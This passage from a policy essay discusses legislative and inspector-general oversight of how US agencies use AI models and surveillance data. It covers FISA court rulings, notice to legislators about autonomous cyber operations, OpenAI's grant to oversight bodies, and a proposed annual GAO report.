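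In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them. This gives other inspectors general a reason to avoid subjects that matter to the president. *Guardrails for Democracy* (Starr 2026) discusses the firings alongside agencies' use of personal data for unauthorized purposes, and proposes new laws against both.

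Even a secure inspector needs accurate records. An audit by the Government Accountability Office, GAO (2026), examined the FBI's "assessments", inquiries that agents can open without specific facts pointing to a crime. It found that the bureau relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules, which the FBI noted probably produces an undercount. A count of how often officials misused AI users' records would have the same weakness if it relied on those officials to report themselves.

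The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also depend heavily on the government to report its own violations, but they sometimes rule against it. They exposed the FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data and, according to a coalition letter published by Free Press, ruled that one type of company did not have to help with collection.

The court's latest ruling on the program is still secret while Congress debates whether to renew the program. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court renewed Section 702 collection on March 17 and that, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the government had to release the ruling within 180 days. A US senator says the court "found major compliance problems". EPIC requested the ruling in October. The intelligence director's office agreed to speed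 up the request but then stopped replying, so EPIC sued on November 24.

Members of the intelligence committees can learn about secret programs but often cannot discuss them publicly. In March 2013 Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules barred him from saying so publicly, and the country learned the truth from Snowden three months later. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chair, signed the letter asking for the administration's standards on AI models (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He had either received no answer or received one he could not make public.

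### Telling legislators about an operation

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing an offensive cyber system that can act without a person approving each attack and could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had reviewed the legal responsibility for the system and whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee could then question the reviewers in private, because officials can invent a written assurance more easily than they can keep a false story consistent under questioning.

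Few committees could lawfully receive such a notice. Malik and colleagues examined six democracies and found that at most one, the United States, has a suitable body. Australia's law gives its committee access to secrets but bars it from reviewing particular operations. In Britain, the prime minister must agree that an operation is over before the committee can consider it. Governments accepted committees with access to secrets partly because the committees promised not to interfere in current operations.

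The researchers classified the laws themselves and checked their work with three runs of a language model. The runs matched the researchers' entries exactly only 53% of the time, but produced the same overall share of one country in six.

Even in the United States, which congressional committees are told about an operation depends on who carries it out. Covert intelligence operations are reported to the intelligence committees, and military ones to the armed services committees. Because one person directs both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the same AI model could support either kind. Section 395 of Title 10 of the US Code requires written notice to the armed services committees within 48 hours after certain sensitive military cyber operations. Malik and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they complain that these committees get only quarterly briefings on cyber operations but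 must hear within 48 hours about a sensitive military operation such as a raid to capture someone. Notice at authorization would still inform the committees earlier than Section 395 does.

Canada offers a workable compromise. A minister can block its committee from reviewing a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block lasts only until the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a requirement for immediate notice. The security risk is that one more group of people would know about a live operation. Their proposal would also leave many systems uncovered, because it excludes defensive tools and systems whose operators approve each attack. It would not require an agency to notify anyone if the agency used a model to search purchased data about Americans.

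### OpenAI's $5 million for overseers

*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced on August 18 that OpenAI would give government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products over the next year. OpenAI also plans to test tools that let authorized reviewers examine the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including what officials asked a model and what the model did. The oversight bodies would control the evidence and findings.

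AI tools that help review agencies' searches could be valuable, especially when there are many searches to check. The FBI searched for Americans' information in Section 702 data 7,413 times in 2025. At 15 minutes per search, one reviewer could check them all in about a year. At the same rate, the 3.4 million searches that the government once counted in one year would have taken more than 400 reviewers a year to check. Caputo argues more broadly that AI could let courts and Congress ask questions about large, technical records without first making the agencies simpler.

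But OpenAI sells models to some of the same agencies. If an inspector used an OpenAI tool to decide whether an agency had misused an OpenAI model, the company would have an interest in the answer, because it could lose a contract over an embarrassing finding. The tool might also share the original model's flaws and approve the same bad reasoning. If 20 bodies shared the $5 million equally, each would get only $250,000, partly in credits that accustom staff to one company's products.

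OpenAI recognizes part of the problem. It promises that the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", and accepts that judging the government is not its job. An oversight body could protect itself further by using a different supplier from the one used by the agency it reviews. It could also test the tool by hiding 50 known violations among 10,000 ordinary records and counting how many it finds. It would be even better for Congress to pay for the tools itself, because it will find it hard to criticize contractors if it relies on their gifts.

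Better oversight tools also increase the power of whoever controls them. A searchable record of every agency's prompts would help an honest inspector find abuse, but a dishonest one could use it to find officials who had investigated the president's friends. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) makes a similar point about computing power: the features that make it governable also make control over it worth acquiring. After *Slaughter*, this risk of misuse is a reason to put some oversight outside the executive branch. The head of the GAO, for example, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress.

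### A model yearly report

Congress could require the agencies to send their figures each year to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which would check them against the underlying records and publish one report. This would require a statute because the executive order gives the GAO no role. The report would not need to name users or targets.

| Subject | What the report would give | What it could withhold |
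|---|---|---|
| Rules | The definition of a covered model, how officials choose partners, and the rule on use | Test questions and the NSA's exact threshold |
| Models | How many agencies reviewed, copied and deleted on time, and every use outside testing, by type | Test methods and the targets of any operation |
| Partners | Names, once the model is on general sale | Partners doing classified work, who would appear only as a number |
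| Restrictions | Each order, its legal basis and how long it lasted | Technical details that would help an attacker |
| People | How many users officials learned about, by legal route, and how many records agencies passed on, cleared or deleted | Identities, open cases and figures for each provider |
| Software flaws | How many agencies received, reported to the maker within a week, or kept for over 90 days | The products and the flaws |
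| Violations | How many inspectors found, and how many staff reported themselves | Names of staff and details of live operations |

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials learned the identities of 1,000 users in a year, 100 through warrants and 900 because companies volunteered them. Agencies shared 300 of these identities with another agency. They cleared 600 of the users and deleted the files of 450 of those they cleared. A public report with these figures would show that voluntary reports had become the main route, and that 150 cleared people were still on file. The tester would not learn whether one of those files was theirs, but a senator could ask why the agencies had kept any of them.

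The report should count people as well as requests, because a single reverse search can return a thousand names. It should also state how many searches broke the rules and how many helped an investigation, because totals alone cannot show whether a drop in searches is an improvement. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. A privacy advocate could see this as restraint, while the privacy board's staff feared that threats would be missed.

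Some totals may be too sensitive to publish exactly. The report could instead use ranges, with "none" as its own category, followed by 1 to 9, 10 to 99, and so on. This would be better than the ranges that companies must use to report intelligence demands, which start at zero. Combining the totals for all providers would keep a foreign hacking group from learning which company's records the NSA had obtained.

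The report could leave out product names and open cases and still be useful, but it would lose most of its value without figures on transfers between agencies, overdue deletions, flaws that agencies kept or uses of test models in operations, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn about these. If officials insisted on withholding one of those figures, the GAO could give it to the intelligence and armed services committees and say publicly that it had done so.

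Congress should also decide in advance what happens if the report is late, since the missed deadline for the surveillance court's ruling has so far led only to a lawsuit. Congress could suspend the agencies' authority to share named records with one another until the report appears, except in emergencies. Model testing and warnings to hospitals would continue.
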